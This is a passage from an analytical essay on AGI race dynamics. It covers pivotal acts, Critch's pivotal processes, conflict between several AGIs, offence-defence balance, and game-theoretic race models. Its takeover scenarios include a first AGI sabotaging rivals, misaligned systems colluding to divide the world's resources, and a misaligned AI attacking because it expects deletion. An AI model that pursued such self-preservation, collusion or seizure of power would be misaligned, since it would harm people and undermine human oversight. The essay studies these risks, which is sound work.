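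The blogger Scott Alexander took a position between them in a comment on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*. He agreed that founding a company to commit a pivotal act was not necessarily a good idea. But he thought that good people who happened to be able to perform one should do it. By then they would have learned that AGI had arrived, that its abilities had grown fast, and that regulation had failed to stop them. He did not expect this norm to cause racing, because bad people would ignore it and good people would be happy for any good team to win.

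This works only if the good teams recognise each other, and almost every developer thinks it is one of them. A company that hears of the norm can't be sure its competitors consider it a good team, so it still has some reason to hurry.

### A process instead of an act

Critch thinks that, to shut down dangerous AI in an emergency, humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware, such as devices that give off an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that ruins electronics. But he objects to AGI companies being the ones who plan to build them.

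In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch distinguishes two ways to reach a *pivotal outcome*, a change in the world that puts humanity on a safer course. A single institution could impose the change, which would be a *pivotal act*, or many institutions could each bring about part of it, which he calls a *pivotal process*. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. One company might design the emitters, another might build them, and each state might install them on its own territory. Critch does not claim that this approach will succeed, but he considers it safer than a single act because the world changes piece by piece, and more practical because nobody has to staff a laboratory with people who think like villains.

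Critch quotes Yudkowsky's item 7 with approval, and both think a single act strong enough to stop everyone else from building AGI would be dangerous. Yudkowsky concludes that somebody must learn to align a system capable of such an act, while Critch concludes that no single actor should attempt one.

In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He said he used the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary these things are, and that Critch's proposal sounded less scary only because it was vaguer. This criticism is fair, because a network that can destroy any computer anywhere gives somebody a great deal of power, however many institutions built it. If each state controlled the emitters in its own territory, no one would hold all of that power, but a state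 could then protect a dangerous project by leaving its emitters off.

Other commenters doubted that it could work technically. One argued that a program that could recognise rogue AI would have to be complicated, take in data from many places and need frequent updates, so a superhuman hacker could probably get into it. Another said a pulse emitter would be something like a missile with a small explosion, and asked what would happen if the system detected a rogue AI in China or Russia, since a false alarm could start a war.

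Institutions may also be too slow. A commenter on Critch's first post pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Despite many proposals for regulation and many frightening demonstrations, he wrote, the world had still not banned it. He expected AI to be harder to regulate, because its problems are less obvious and there is far more money in it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who disagrees with Yudkowsky on other points, grants in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that even if people agreed about the danger, there is a good chance the world would respond in a totally unproductive way.

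Events in 2026 give some support to Critch's expectation that surprising capabilities would arrive before decisive ones and change people's minds. Axios reports that a burst of progress, including the release of GPT-6 Astra, fuelled an argument inside OpenAI about how far and how fast the race could safely go. Earlier in the summer, Leo Gao of OpenAI's technical staff wrote, alongside a petition that Axios covered, that developers must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. He and the others who wanted common limits were asking for a process. But Critch was counting on neutral outsiders with the power to regulate, and a worried employee at an AI company isn't neutral and can't bind the company's competitors.

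Some people expect no decisive moment. A comment on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* predicts that as AI becomes more powerful, developers will increasingly want parts of alignment because aligned systems perform better. Such pressures could eventually become strong enough without any event that looked important when it happened, though the commenter does not claim that this one alone will make AI safe. It would help most with careless developers and hardly at all with a developer who wants to seize power.

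### If the first attack wins

In a comment to Herd about *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway*, a reader argued that if a later attacker can win by striking first, the first developer could have performed a pivotal act. This dilemma matters to both sides of the dispute. Herd answered that scrupulous owners will put off a bloody act that ruthless owners would not delay.

Herd had in mind a first AGI developed while AI is improving fairly slowly. It would not be able to make tiny robots that melt chips, so it would have to break into rival projects' computers, sabotage their work and then monitor everyone to prevent new projects. This could fail, or escalate to nuclear war.

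I think Herd's answer is mostly right, because a decent owner wants to stop dangerous AI while leaving everyone else alive and reasonably free, which rules out methods a ruthless owner could use. Herd's examples include bombing data centres and the people who run them, and using faked messages to trick other countries into nuclear war. With more methods to choose from, a ruthless owner may be able to win when a decent one can't. He would also find it easier to stop people from rebuilding their chip factories afterwards, because he would have killed or enslaved them.

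How much this matters depends on how hard it is to attack. If a first strike could stop the other developers easily and with almost no bloodshed, the first developer's scruples would be a poor reason to leave the job to someone worse. If strong defences made every first strike fail, nobody could perform a pivotal act by force, but there would be less need for one. The scrupulous developer is in the most trouble between these extremes, when an attack would work but would kill a great many people. Even with strong defences, someone who only wanted to destroy things might succeed, because he would not need to keep control of anything.

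Herd has some hope that a few owners of AGI could stop further projects together if they had similar values, particularly if political pressure had pushed them towards this in advance. That would be less frightening than one company acting alone and quicker than waiting for the whole world to agree, but it has to happen while there are still only a few owners.

### When an attempt would be worth the risk

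Alexander thought a team should decide by ordinary cost-benefit analysis, weighing the risk that its own AI is misaligned if it acts now against the risk that someone else builds a misaligned one if it waits. In the five-builder example, four developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the total risk is 34% if the fifth abstains.

Suppose instead that the fifth developer builds an AGI. It is careful, so its own risk is only 2%, and it has a 50% chance of stopping the other four. If the attempt itself can do no harm, the total risk is

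0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5 × 0.34 ≈ 0.19, or 19%.

That is a large improvement on 34%. But attacking four companies, and perhaps the governments that protect them, is not harmless. Let *a* be the chance that the attempt causes a catastrophe. The total risk becomes

1 − 0.98 × (1 − *a*) × (1 − 0.5 × 0.34),

which reaches 34% when *a* is about 19%. (That both answers come to 19% is a coincidence.) Below that figure, the attempt makes the world safer than abstaining would, and above it, more dangerous. The result changes a good deal with the other numbers.

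| What changes | Total risk if the attempt is harmless | Chance of causing a catastrophe at which the attempt breaks even with abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% | 19% |
| The chance of stopping the others is 10% | 32% | 3% |
| The chance of stopping the others is 90% | 5% | 31% |
| The developer's own risk is 10% | 25% | 12% |
| The developer's own risk is 20% | 34% | 1% |
| The others hear of the plan and hurry, and their risk rises to 15% each | 25% | 12% |
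| Success only buys time, which halves the risk from each of the others | 28% | 9% |
| The others' risk is 50% each, whatever the developer does | 48% | 88% |

In the last row, abstaining leaves a 94% risk, so almost any attempt looks worthwhile. Yudkowsky's view is close to this. He writes in *AGI Ruin* that he would accept an AGI that could carry out a pivotal act with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. This follows fairly directly from his belief that everyone will otherwise die, though most people would find it monstrous. Someone with the same values who puts each rival's risk at 10% should be far more reluctant to make the attempt.

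The calculation assumes that:

- all the risks are independent;
- the attempt stops all four of the others or none of them;
- except in the row where success only buys time, they stay stopped;
- the fifth developer gets its AGI before any of the others has caused a catastrophe;
- a failed attempt does not make the others any more reckless.

It also leaves out any harm short of catastrophe, such as a war that killed ten million people or a company that stopped its rivals and then ruled the world badly for a century. Including such harms would lower the break-even figure, perhaps by a lot.

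The developer has to estimate all of this itself, and it will probably be too optimistic. If it thinks its attempt has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the true figure is 30%, it will go ahead and raise the total risk from 34% to 43%. This mistake is more likely when several developers could make the attempt, because the one that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to try, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

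A developer could also abstain and work for an agreement to stop the other four. Suppose the attempt has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, so that the total risk is 27%. Seeking an agreement would carry the same total risk if it had about a 22% chance of succeeding and did no harm if it failed. Someone should therefore prefer Critch's kind of process to the attempt if they give it a 25% chance of success, but not if they give it 1%.

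## What several AGI projects might do to one another

If nobody carries out a pivotal act, no agreement holds, and the later developers build their AGIs, several powerful systems will exist at once. Everyone's safety will then depend on how those systems and their owners treat one another.

### Can the first system overpower the second?

In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask how likely it is that a single AGI ends up in control, given that at least one exists. They call this the *polarity problem*. They consider AGIs that plan ahead, seek power and can improve themselves. The first such AGI has a motive to disable every potential rival before they can interfere with it, and the second has a motive to prepare a defence.

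Let L be the lead, A the time it takes to plan and carry out an attack, and D the time it takes to put up a defence. Each system also needs some time T after it comes into existence before it can do either. The first system can attack at time T + A. The second starts L later, so its defence is ready at L + T + D. The first system therefore ends up in control if

A < L + D.

If T is the same for both systems, it cancels out. This condition favours the first system, because if attack and defence take equally long, any lead is enough.

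In one of the model's examples, the lead averages 60 days, an attack takes about 6 days and a defence about 3, and the first system is almost certain to win. In another, the lead is 15 days, an attack takes 30, and the first system has only a 0.3% chance of winning. If the attack took 20 days, that chance would be about 32%. Nobody knows the real values, so the model is more useful for showing which factors matter than for predicting who wins.

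The first developer can show restraint in two ways. It may build an AGI but decline to attack anyone and work on defence instead. The second system can then overpower it only if the defence takes longer than the lead and the attack combined (L + A < D). With a lead of 60 days and an attack time of 6, the first developer would have 66 days to prepare. Alternatively, the first developer may never build an AGI. The second developer then becomes the leader, and its lead over the third works in its favour.

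The model's assumption that a system can complete a defence favours defenders. A real defence would have to work against attacks that nobody has invented yet and protect the rest of the world as well as the first developer.

### Would many systems be safer than one?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a world with many AGIs. They imagine that each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity. If one AGI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned, which they think gives humanity better odds. People might also keep some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do.

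This works only if aligning a tenth of the systems is enough. The table shows the chance that enough systems are aligned if each has an independent 10% chance of being aligned.

| Share that must be aligned to keep people safe | One system | Ten systems | A hundred systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10% | 10% | 65% | 55% |
| At least 20% | 10% | 26% | 0.2% |
| At least 30% | 10% | 7% | Almost zero |

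With a hundred systems, the aligned share will almost certainly be close to 10%. That is good if a tenth of the systems can protect us, but terrible if it takes a fifth. With a single system, there is at least some chance that it is aligned.

The systems may also share flaws, as in the five-builder example. If the same hidden flaw determines whether each system is aligned, there is a 10% chance that all are aligned and a 90% chance that none is, however many there are. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* points out that such failures are hard to spot because similar systems can all reach the same wrong answer with high confidence, which looks like agreement to the people watching them. Anyone who hoped that aligned AGIs would warn about the others might take the lack of warnings as a sign that all the systems are aligned.

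An aligned minority might also lose a fight, because it has to keep people alive while its opponents can use weapons that would kill them. But nine misaligned AGIs with nine different goals are not automatically allies, so the aligned one may find partners among them, though nobody knows how often it would.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that people could die as bystanders in a long war between AGIs. But if one aligned system in ten were enough, such wars would have to cause human extinction about 85% of the time before a single AGI became the better option. Their conclusion therefore depends more on how much a minority of aligned systems can do than on how often wars break out.

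The thought experiment also gives every developer the same odds of building an aligned AGI. Suppose instead that the first developer is careful and its AGI has a 50% chance of being aligned, while the nine that follow have 10% each. If the first AGI takes control, humanity has a 50% chance of a good outcome. If all ten coexist, that chance is about 81% when one aligned system is enough, but only 42% when it takes two. So the case for letting later developers proceed is strong if a single aligned AGI can protect humanity from the others, and fairly weak otherwise.

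### Which side has the advantage?

A lone defender's prospects depend on the offence-defence balance, which may differ for each kind of attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein start with hacking. Suppose a program has 100 security flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find one at random. There is a 99% chance that they find different flaws, and the attacker then gets in. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the balance to shift towards defence as both sides invest more, because the defender eventually fixes most or all of the flaws.

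That shift could come very late. If each side finds 99 of the 100 flaws at random, the attacker still has a 99% chance of knowing the one that the defender missed. The defender does much better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, easiest first. It can then find and fix whatever the attacker would find, provided it searches at least as hard and starts early enough. Defenders with a similar AI could come close to this. That is a reason to give defenders early access to the best systems, and a drawback of withholding such a system from everyone.

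Physical attacks are harder to guard against in time. A company can send a software fix to millions of computers overnight, but nobody can protect millions of people from a new pathogen that quickly.

Tyre's two conditions for a pre-emptive act, which Herd quotes in a footnote, apply to attacks of every kind. Some way of fighting must favour either attack or superior intelligence, and it must be cheap or easy to hide. In *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, Tyre explains the part about intelligence with two fleets of drones, one run by an AI with a "smartness" of 100 and the other by an AI with a smartness of 150. If the duller AI needs only a few extra drones to make up the difference, people have some protection, because they and their weaker AIs start with most of the world's equipment. But if it needs a vast number, a slightly smarter newcomer could beat everyone.

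Even if defence has the advantage when the first AI scientists appear, Tyre expects the next generation to make new weapons possible within months, which could change the balance. If each generation had a 10% chance of producing a weapon that met his conditions, the chance of at least one such weapon would pass 50% by the seventh generation.

New technology helps defenders too. In Tyre's own examples, ironclad ships ended the dominance of naval cannon, and convoys defeated the submarines that hunted merchant ships. One of his readers added that German submarines nearly cut off Allied shipping in the First World War, and Germany still lost. An advantage in one kind of fighting does not always win a war. But an AGI's victims might not have time to find a defense, as the Allies did with convoys.

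Defenders usually rely on several imperfect layers, so that one catches what another misses. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Barten and Martin, 2025) recommends this approach but warns that defeat in a single domain, such as biological weapons, could be enough for a takeover. Suppose there are five domains with three independent layers each, and every layer misses 20% of attacks. An attacker who tries all five domains gets through about 4% of the time. If one domain has only a single layer, the figure rises to about 23%. Defenders who know which domain is weakest should therefore spend their effort there.

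### A defender that has to obey the law

The owner of an AGI that follows orders can go to prison for what it does. Barten and Martin think this puts a defensive AGI at a serious disadvantage. An attacker's AGI can break into servers, spend stolen money and deceive people into helping it. The defender can't lawfully do these things, although it may have more money, public trust and the help of the authorities. Barten and Martin describe five legal forms a defensive AGI could take, each with different limits.

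| Form | Main limit |
|---|---|
| Private security company | It has few powers outside its clients' own computers. |
| Police | They can act only on their own territory and after someone has broken the law. |
| Army | It normally can't act against its own citizens, and other countries may treat its actions abroad as war. |
| Secret service | It may work outside local law, but discovery could cause an escalation. |
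| Adviser running much of the state | It must keep to the constitution, and may need a democratic mandate that people would refuse. |

It also matters whether the attacking AGI's owner agrees to its destruction. A careless developer whose system has escaped will probably welcome help, but a would-be conqueror will refuse, and so will a developer who doesn't believe his system is dangerous. If the owner refuses, the police might have to wait for a crime, and they might never have grounds to act if the AGI is gaining power entirely by lawful persuasion.

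Public distrust could make the law hard to change. Barten and Martin expect that the more powerful a defensive AGI is, the stronger the backlash will be if it breaks the law. In the extreme case, it might have to take over the world before it could act even slightly outside the law. Legislators could give it wider powers in advance, but those powers might also threaten people.

The law is probably less rigid than this suggests, because governments often give themselves new powers in an emergency. But they need some warning, and an attack lasting a few days might not give them any. In a comment on the post, Herd accepted that such defences could help against AGI but doubted they would work against a system with truly superhuman strategy. He thought they might gain months or years.

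### Copying whatever works

People might be able to keep their share of influence over the future by imitating a misaligned AI, without having to defeat it. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, considers the idea that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has a comparable strategy that would gain them about as much influence. If the AI can get rich by building chip factories, people with aligned AIs can build them too. If people start with 99% of the world's resources, they should end up with roughly 99% of the influence, and they can decide later what to do with it.

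The name comes from game theory. In some symmetrical games, the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could make a harmless opening move and then use the same method.

In the comments on the post, Wei Dai objected that the assumption is better understood as a goal, because people make mistakes about what will serve them in the long run. An aligned AI that respects its users' wishes may defer to those mistakes, he argued, while a misaligned one can exploit them. Christiano replied that he meant an AI that does what its users would want on reflection, which includes helping them gain influence and stay in control. But he agreed that people might hand their resources to a misaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. He also accepted that an AI that cares more than people do about the distant future could gain a one-time advantage.

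Copying fails more obviously when the strategy is destructive. A misaligned AI that doesn't need food or air could gain by poisoning the planet, but people could not gain by doing it first. The law also forbids some moves a defender would have to copy.

The assumption requires people to have aligned AIs about as capable as the misaligned one. If every careful developer abstains and a careless one does not, the public may own most of the world's factories but have no AI that can copy what the careless developer's system does. Dai thought that if the assumption could not be made true, it would make more sense to seek enough of an advantage to prevent misaligned AIs from arising, or to get governments to do it together. That raises the dispute over pivotal acts again.

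### Losing control without an attack

People could lose control even if the systems never fight. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, imagines companies buying software that does most of a manager's job. Those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies start to trade mainly with one another, and soon they can mine, build and manufacture without human workers. Their goods are so cheap that nobody can easily show in court that customers have been harmed. By the time people realise that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

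Critch tells the story three ways. Software replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another. In the third, banks and regulators try to keep up. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the automated companies, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. The ending is the same each time because competition pushes in the same direction no matter who takes each step. He calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process* and compares it to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going, and the straggler usually catches up.

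In this story, one company's restraint achieves even less than it does in a race to build a weapon, because its competitors take its customers. Critch thinks people should try both to align individual systems and to reduce the competitive pressure on all of them.

Critch's companies let their shareholders suffocate partly because they do not really serve anyone. Their true goals are whatever happened to produce good business results during the boom, so the story includes a good deal of misalignment. But obedient companies could cause similar harm through pollution if each owner kept the profits from his own factory and suffered only a small part of the damage. Governments now deal with that problem by making rules, and the story depends on governments losing the ability to enforce them. Because the story unfolds over years, governments would have more time to respond than they would in a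 war.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sort the failures of groups of AI systems into three types:

- *Miscoordination* happens when systems with the same goal get in each other's way. In one of their experiments, language models trained on two countries' traffic rules failed to clear a path for emergency vehicles in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2.
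- *Conflict* happens when systems with different goals reach a result that could have been better for some of them and worse for none. It includes war, but also the contest in loosening regulations that Critch describes.
- *Collusion* happens when systems cooperate although people want them to compete, for example by keeping prices high.

Miscoordination will probably become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because more capable systems are better at pursuing goals that clash with what people want from the systems as a group. Alignment won't necessarily prevent conflict. If two governments want the same island, giving each a perfectly obedient AGI does not resolve their dispute.

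*Institutional AI* (2026) draws a similar distinction. It recommends shared standards and better error handling for miscoordination, but attributes conflict and collusion to what each system wants and says safety training may fail to prevent them. This seems too pessimistic about training, since successful training would change what a system wants. The argument is more convincing when systems already do what their owners want but the owners are rivals. Developers also can't find all these problems by testing one system at a time, as *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) emphasises.

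### Rivals that hold each other back

The optimistic view is that many AGIs would restrain one another. Tyre describes a possible network of systems that all punish anyone who breaks certain rules against destruction. Each system would support the network because it could not expect to defeat it. He thinks this could work if his conditions for a pre-emptive act do not hold, the strongest system is not too far ahead of the second strongest, and the systems do not collude.

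Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give some reasons why having more rivals might deter an AGI from attacking. Suppose an AGI values victory at 100, continued peace at 60 and a failed attack at 0. It should attack only if its chance of winning is above 60%. If it faces a single rival and has a 90% chance of winning, it should attack. With five rivals, and an independent 90% chance against each, its chance of beating them all is only 59%, so it should stay at peace.

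The rivals are safer still if the AGI can't tell whether it is ahead, because it would then do better to work on its defences in case someone else may be about to attack. Secrecy therefore helps protect the rivals. If laboratories publish their progress so that they can agree on common limits, they also let the leading AGI know that it is ahead.

Having several rivals gives no protection if they are too similar. If the same security flaw would disable all five, the attacker's chance of success goes back up to 90%. Deterrence also works badly on an AI with nothing to lose. Barten and Martin suggest that a misaligned system might attack even with a small chance of success if it expects its developer to delete it. And someone who only wants to cause destruction doesn't need to beat five rivals.

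Nuclear deterrence is the closest thing to a precedent, but Herd takes limited comfort from it because only nine countries have had to avoid a nuclear war. He thinks a few AGIs and their owners might keep the peace by jointly watching everyone else, though he dislikes the loss of privacy this could involve.

Peace between AGIs might not protect people either. Misaligned systems that were good at making and keeping agreements could avoid a ruinous war by dividing the world's resources among themselves. People would have more say in such a bargain if some of the AGIs making it were aligned with them. A careful developer that decides not to build an AGI gives up the chance to supply an aligned one.

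## Mathematical models of races

The five-builder example assumed how the other developers would respond when one of them abstained. Economists and philosophers have tried to work out that response from what each developer wants. They usually look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own. Their models give different answers about whether one player's restraint makes anyone safer, in large part because they use different assumptions about the prize, the disaster and what rivals can see.

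### A leader that can afford to be careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' safety levels don't matter, because those teams never finish.

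A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1.6, 1.3 and 1.2, everyone knows these figures, and enmity is 1. The second team has nothing to lose, so it drops all its precautions and scores 1.3. The leader can then choose a safety level as high as 0.3, which also gives it a score of 1.3 and wins if ties go to the more capable team. If it were any more cautious, it would lose to a team that is certain to cause a disaster. The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − 0.3, or 70%.

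If the leader withdraws, the team with 1.3 takes the lead, with a margin of only 0.1 over the team with 1.2. This margin is smaller than the first leader's, so it leaves less room for precautions. The highest safety level that lets the new leader stay ahead is 0.1, which raises the risk to 90%.

With less enmity, the second team has something to lose. Let Δ be the leader's margin and *s* its safety. To overtake, the second team must cut its own safety below *s* − Δ, so it can expect a payoff of at most *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). It prefers to stay behind as long as

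*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

Armstrong and colleagues therefore put the winner's safety at Δ/*e*, or at 1 if the margin exceeds the enmity. At full enmity this gives the 0.3 and 0.1 above, and halving the enmity doubles both. When enmity is below 1, this is the safest of several equilibria. A second team that expects to lose may set its own safety needlessly low, which forces the leader to lower its safety towards Δ. At full enmity, the leader's safety has only one equilibrium value.

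### When withdrawing helps

Now suppose the capabilities are 1.6, 1.5 and 1.1. The leader's margin is 0.1, so the risk is 90%. If it withdraws, the next team has a margin of 0.4, and the risk falls to 60%. At full enmity, a leader's withdrawal lowers the risk whenever the gap between second and third place is larger than the gap between first and second.

Armstrong and colleagues draw the teams' capabilities at random, with every value between 0 and some maximum equally likely. The gap between the first and second teams then has the same distribution as the gap between the second and third. So with three or more teams, the leader's withdrawal is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it, and leaves the average risk unchanged. The runner-up's withdrawal can help more. If the team with 1.3 leaves the first race, the leader's margin grows from 0.3 to 0.4 and the risk falls from 70% to 60%.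 If the third team leaves instead, the risk stays at 70%.

A selfish leader may even want to withdraw. In the second example, with enmity of 0.5, a leader that stays in has a safety level of 0.2 and so a payoff of 0.2. If it leaves, the next team's safety level is 0.8, and the leader values that team's success at 0.5, so its payoff is 0.4. At full enmity the leader would never leave, because it gets nothing from another team's success.

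The model leaves out teams that are careless by temperament or wrong about the danger, which is a large omission. Competition is its only reason for cutting corners, so if there are two teams and the leader withdraws, the other chooses complete safety and causes no disaster. The model therefore does not address the fear that a later developer will think the risk is overblown.

### More teams, more enmity, more information

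Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three states of knowledge. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all *n* teams choose the same safety *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Let μ be the maximum capability. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. The cut also adds a risk of ε/*n* from the cases where the team would have won anyway. The expected gain and the added risk balance when *s* = μ/(*en*).

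If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so weak teams take the biggest risks. If everyone knows everything, the winner's safety is Δ/*e*, as above. The average margin is μ/(*n* + 1), which makes the total risk 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) when μ is less than *e*. The formulas give these risks when the maximum capability is 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows anything | Each team knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
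|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk of disaster. Adding teams usually raises it, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

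Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows its position. A team that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions, while one that knows nothing chooses a moderate level. By this reasoning, a laboratory that demonstrates a powerful system and then withholds it may do harm by showing the others where they stand. But teams in the model choose only once and never see how their rivals react, so they can't use information to reward each other for slowing down.

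### When the most reckless player sets the risk

In Armstrong's model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, lets every player cause one. Each chooses how loosely to restrict its technology, and looser restrictions make the technology stronger. Somewhere there is a level of looseness that triggers a catastrophe, but nobody knows where. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that looseness *x* is enough, the risk to everybody is *F*(*x*max), where *x*max is the loosest choice anyone makes. Player *i*'s expected payoff is

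[1 − *F*(*x*max)] × *wᵢ* × *πᵢ* − *F*(*x*max).

Here *πᵢ* is the value of winning, on a scale where a catastrophe is a loss of 1, and *wᵢ* is the player's chance of winning. That chance equals *xᵢ*^α divided by the sum of *x*^α over all players. A higher α makes a technological edge more decisive.

In this model, one player's restraint doesn't make catastrophe less likely if another player is just as reckless. Suppose two players both choose a looseness of 1, and α is 1. If one reduces its looseness to 0.5, its chance of winning falls from a half to a third, but the probability of catastrophe stays at *F*(1). That player would do better to return to 1. So in any equilibrium where players don't randomise, everyone is equally reckless, and the player who most wants to win determines how reckless they all are. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, except that the cause is ambition rather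 than error.

The temptation to loosen restrictions is proportional to α(*N* − 1)π/(*N*(*N* + π)), where *N* is the number of players and π is the prize for the keenest one. If the prize is worth a tenth of the loss in a catastrophe, this expression equals 0.024α for two players and 0.016α for five, because a small edge matters less when there are more players. A cautious player that leaves a field of five altogether may therefore make the other four slightly more reckless. Two players are the worst case, and one alone would be safer than any group. Polborn notes that this depends on the prize being fairly small. If it were worth ten times the loss, the figures would be 0.42α for two players and 0.53α for five, so extra players would increase the temptation.

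### Racing for something with negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a working paper by economists and political scientists, models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk that AGI causes a catastrophe but delays its arrival. In the model, if the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

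They also find a critical market size. Below it, a firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI. Above it, firms race although reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Suppose success is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others, a disaster costs each firm 300, and the risk is 30% whoever wins. These figures are invented, but they show how this can happen. A firm that wins can expect

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20.

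A losing firm can expect −90, since it suffers the same disaster with no chance of the prize. Both firms would be better off if nobody built AGI, but each would rather win than lose. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are nevertheless fairly optimistic about restraint. If one firm can credibly commit to going more slowly and spending more on safety, they expect its competitors to slow down too. In the example with two evenly matched firms, each expects a payoff of −55 from racing, the average of −20 and −90. If one withdraws and the other, with no one to beat, cuts its risk below about 18%, the firm that withdrew is better off than if it had raced. A government project that put safety before speed could also lead private firms to slow down.

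The result about fragmentation also bears on Karnofsky's worry that ambitious staff would move to competitors if Anthropic dropped out. In this model, moving one firm's resources to the others still lowers the risk, because a less crowded race leaves each firm more room for safety. That is reassuring if the firms care equally about safety, as they effectively do in the model, but Karnofsky's complaint is that real firms don't.

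Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it raises the risk only when the number of firms exceeds the critical market size. With fewer firms, extra resources may make AGI safer when it arrives. Limits on compute could therefore make AGI riskier in a small industry, although they would still delay it.

### Why waiting may protect nobody

Tan (2026) is more pessimistic in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. A company facing an uncertain, irreversible investment ordinarily has good reason to wait, because it can let a rival make the first mistakes. Tan argues that this reason disappears when a rival's mistake would ruin everyone. He also assumes that the second developer of AGI gets almost nothing.

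His model has two players deciding when to deploy as the value of AGI fluctuates, but a stripped-down version gives the idea. Let *V* be the prize, *I* the cost of deploying, *D* the harm a disaster does to each player and *p* its probability. Deploying first is worth (1 − *p*)*V* − *pD* − *I*. Letting the rival deploy first is worth −*pD*. A player deploys if the first amount is larger, and since −*pD* is in both, it cancels out. The condition is simply

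(1 − *p*)*V* > *I*.

With *p* at 30%, *D* at 300 and *I* at 10, a player deploys for any prize above about 14, but deployment has a positive expected value only above about 143. Tan calls the range between these limits the "suicide region". If the harm *D* doubles to 600, the lower limit stays at about 14 and the upper limit rises to about 271, so a worse disaster widens the region without deterring anyone. He concludes that "warning shots", disasters short of extinction, won't slow the race either.

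Tan's remedies change the payoffs. If the winner has to share enough of the prize, coming second is less bad. If the law makes a developer liable for 2*D*, the total harm to both players, the developer has to weigh all of that harm before deploying. Tan admits that liability couldn't be enforced after extinction, but he thinks it could still deter reckless deployment, because a developer can't tell in advance whether a failure would be survivable. It would not deter a developer certain that any failure would kill everyone.

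The cancellation depends on two assumptions that matter a great deal for restraint: that the rival will certainly deploy if we don't, and that its AGI will be exactly as dangerous as ours. Let *q* be the chance that the rival deploys anyway and *p*′ the risk from its system. Waiting is then worth −*qp*′*D*, and a player deploys if

(1 − *p*)*V* > *I* + (*p* − *qp*′)*D*.

| What the player believes about its rival | Smallest prize for which it deploys |
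|---|---|
| Certain to deploy, with the same 30% risk | 14 |
| 90% likely to deploy, with the same risk | 27 |
| 50% likely to deploy, with the same risk | 79 |
| Will not deploy | 143 |
| Certain to deploy, but with a 10% risk | 100 |
| Certain to deploy, with a 60% risk | No prize needed |

The last row shows the argument many safety-minded developers give for staying in the race. A company that thinks its rival is twice as dangerous will deploy even if it gains nothing from winning, and its incentive to deploy grows with the severity of the disaster. Its rival may also think that the company is twice as dangerous.

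### When mutual restraint is stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the policy research organisation RAND, models the choice two countries face before a race begins. Each country chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risks. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. That country receives *A* and the other receives *B*, which is also positive because a country can benefit from adopting AGI that another country built.

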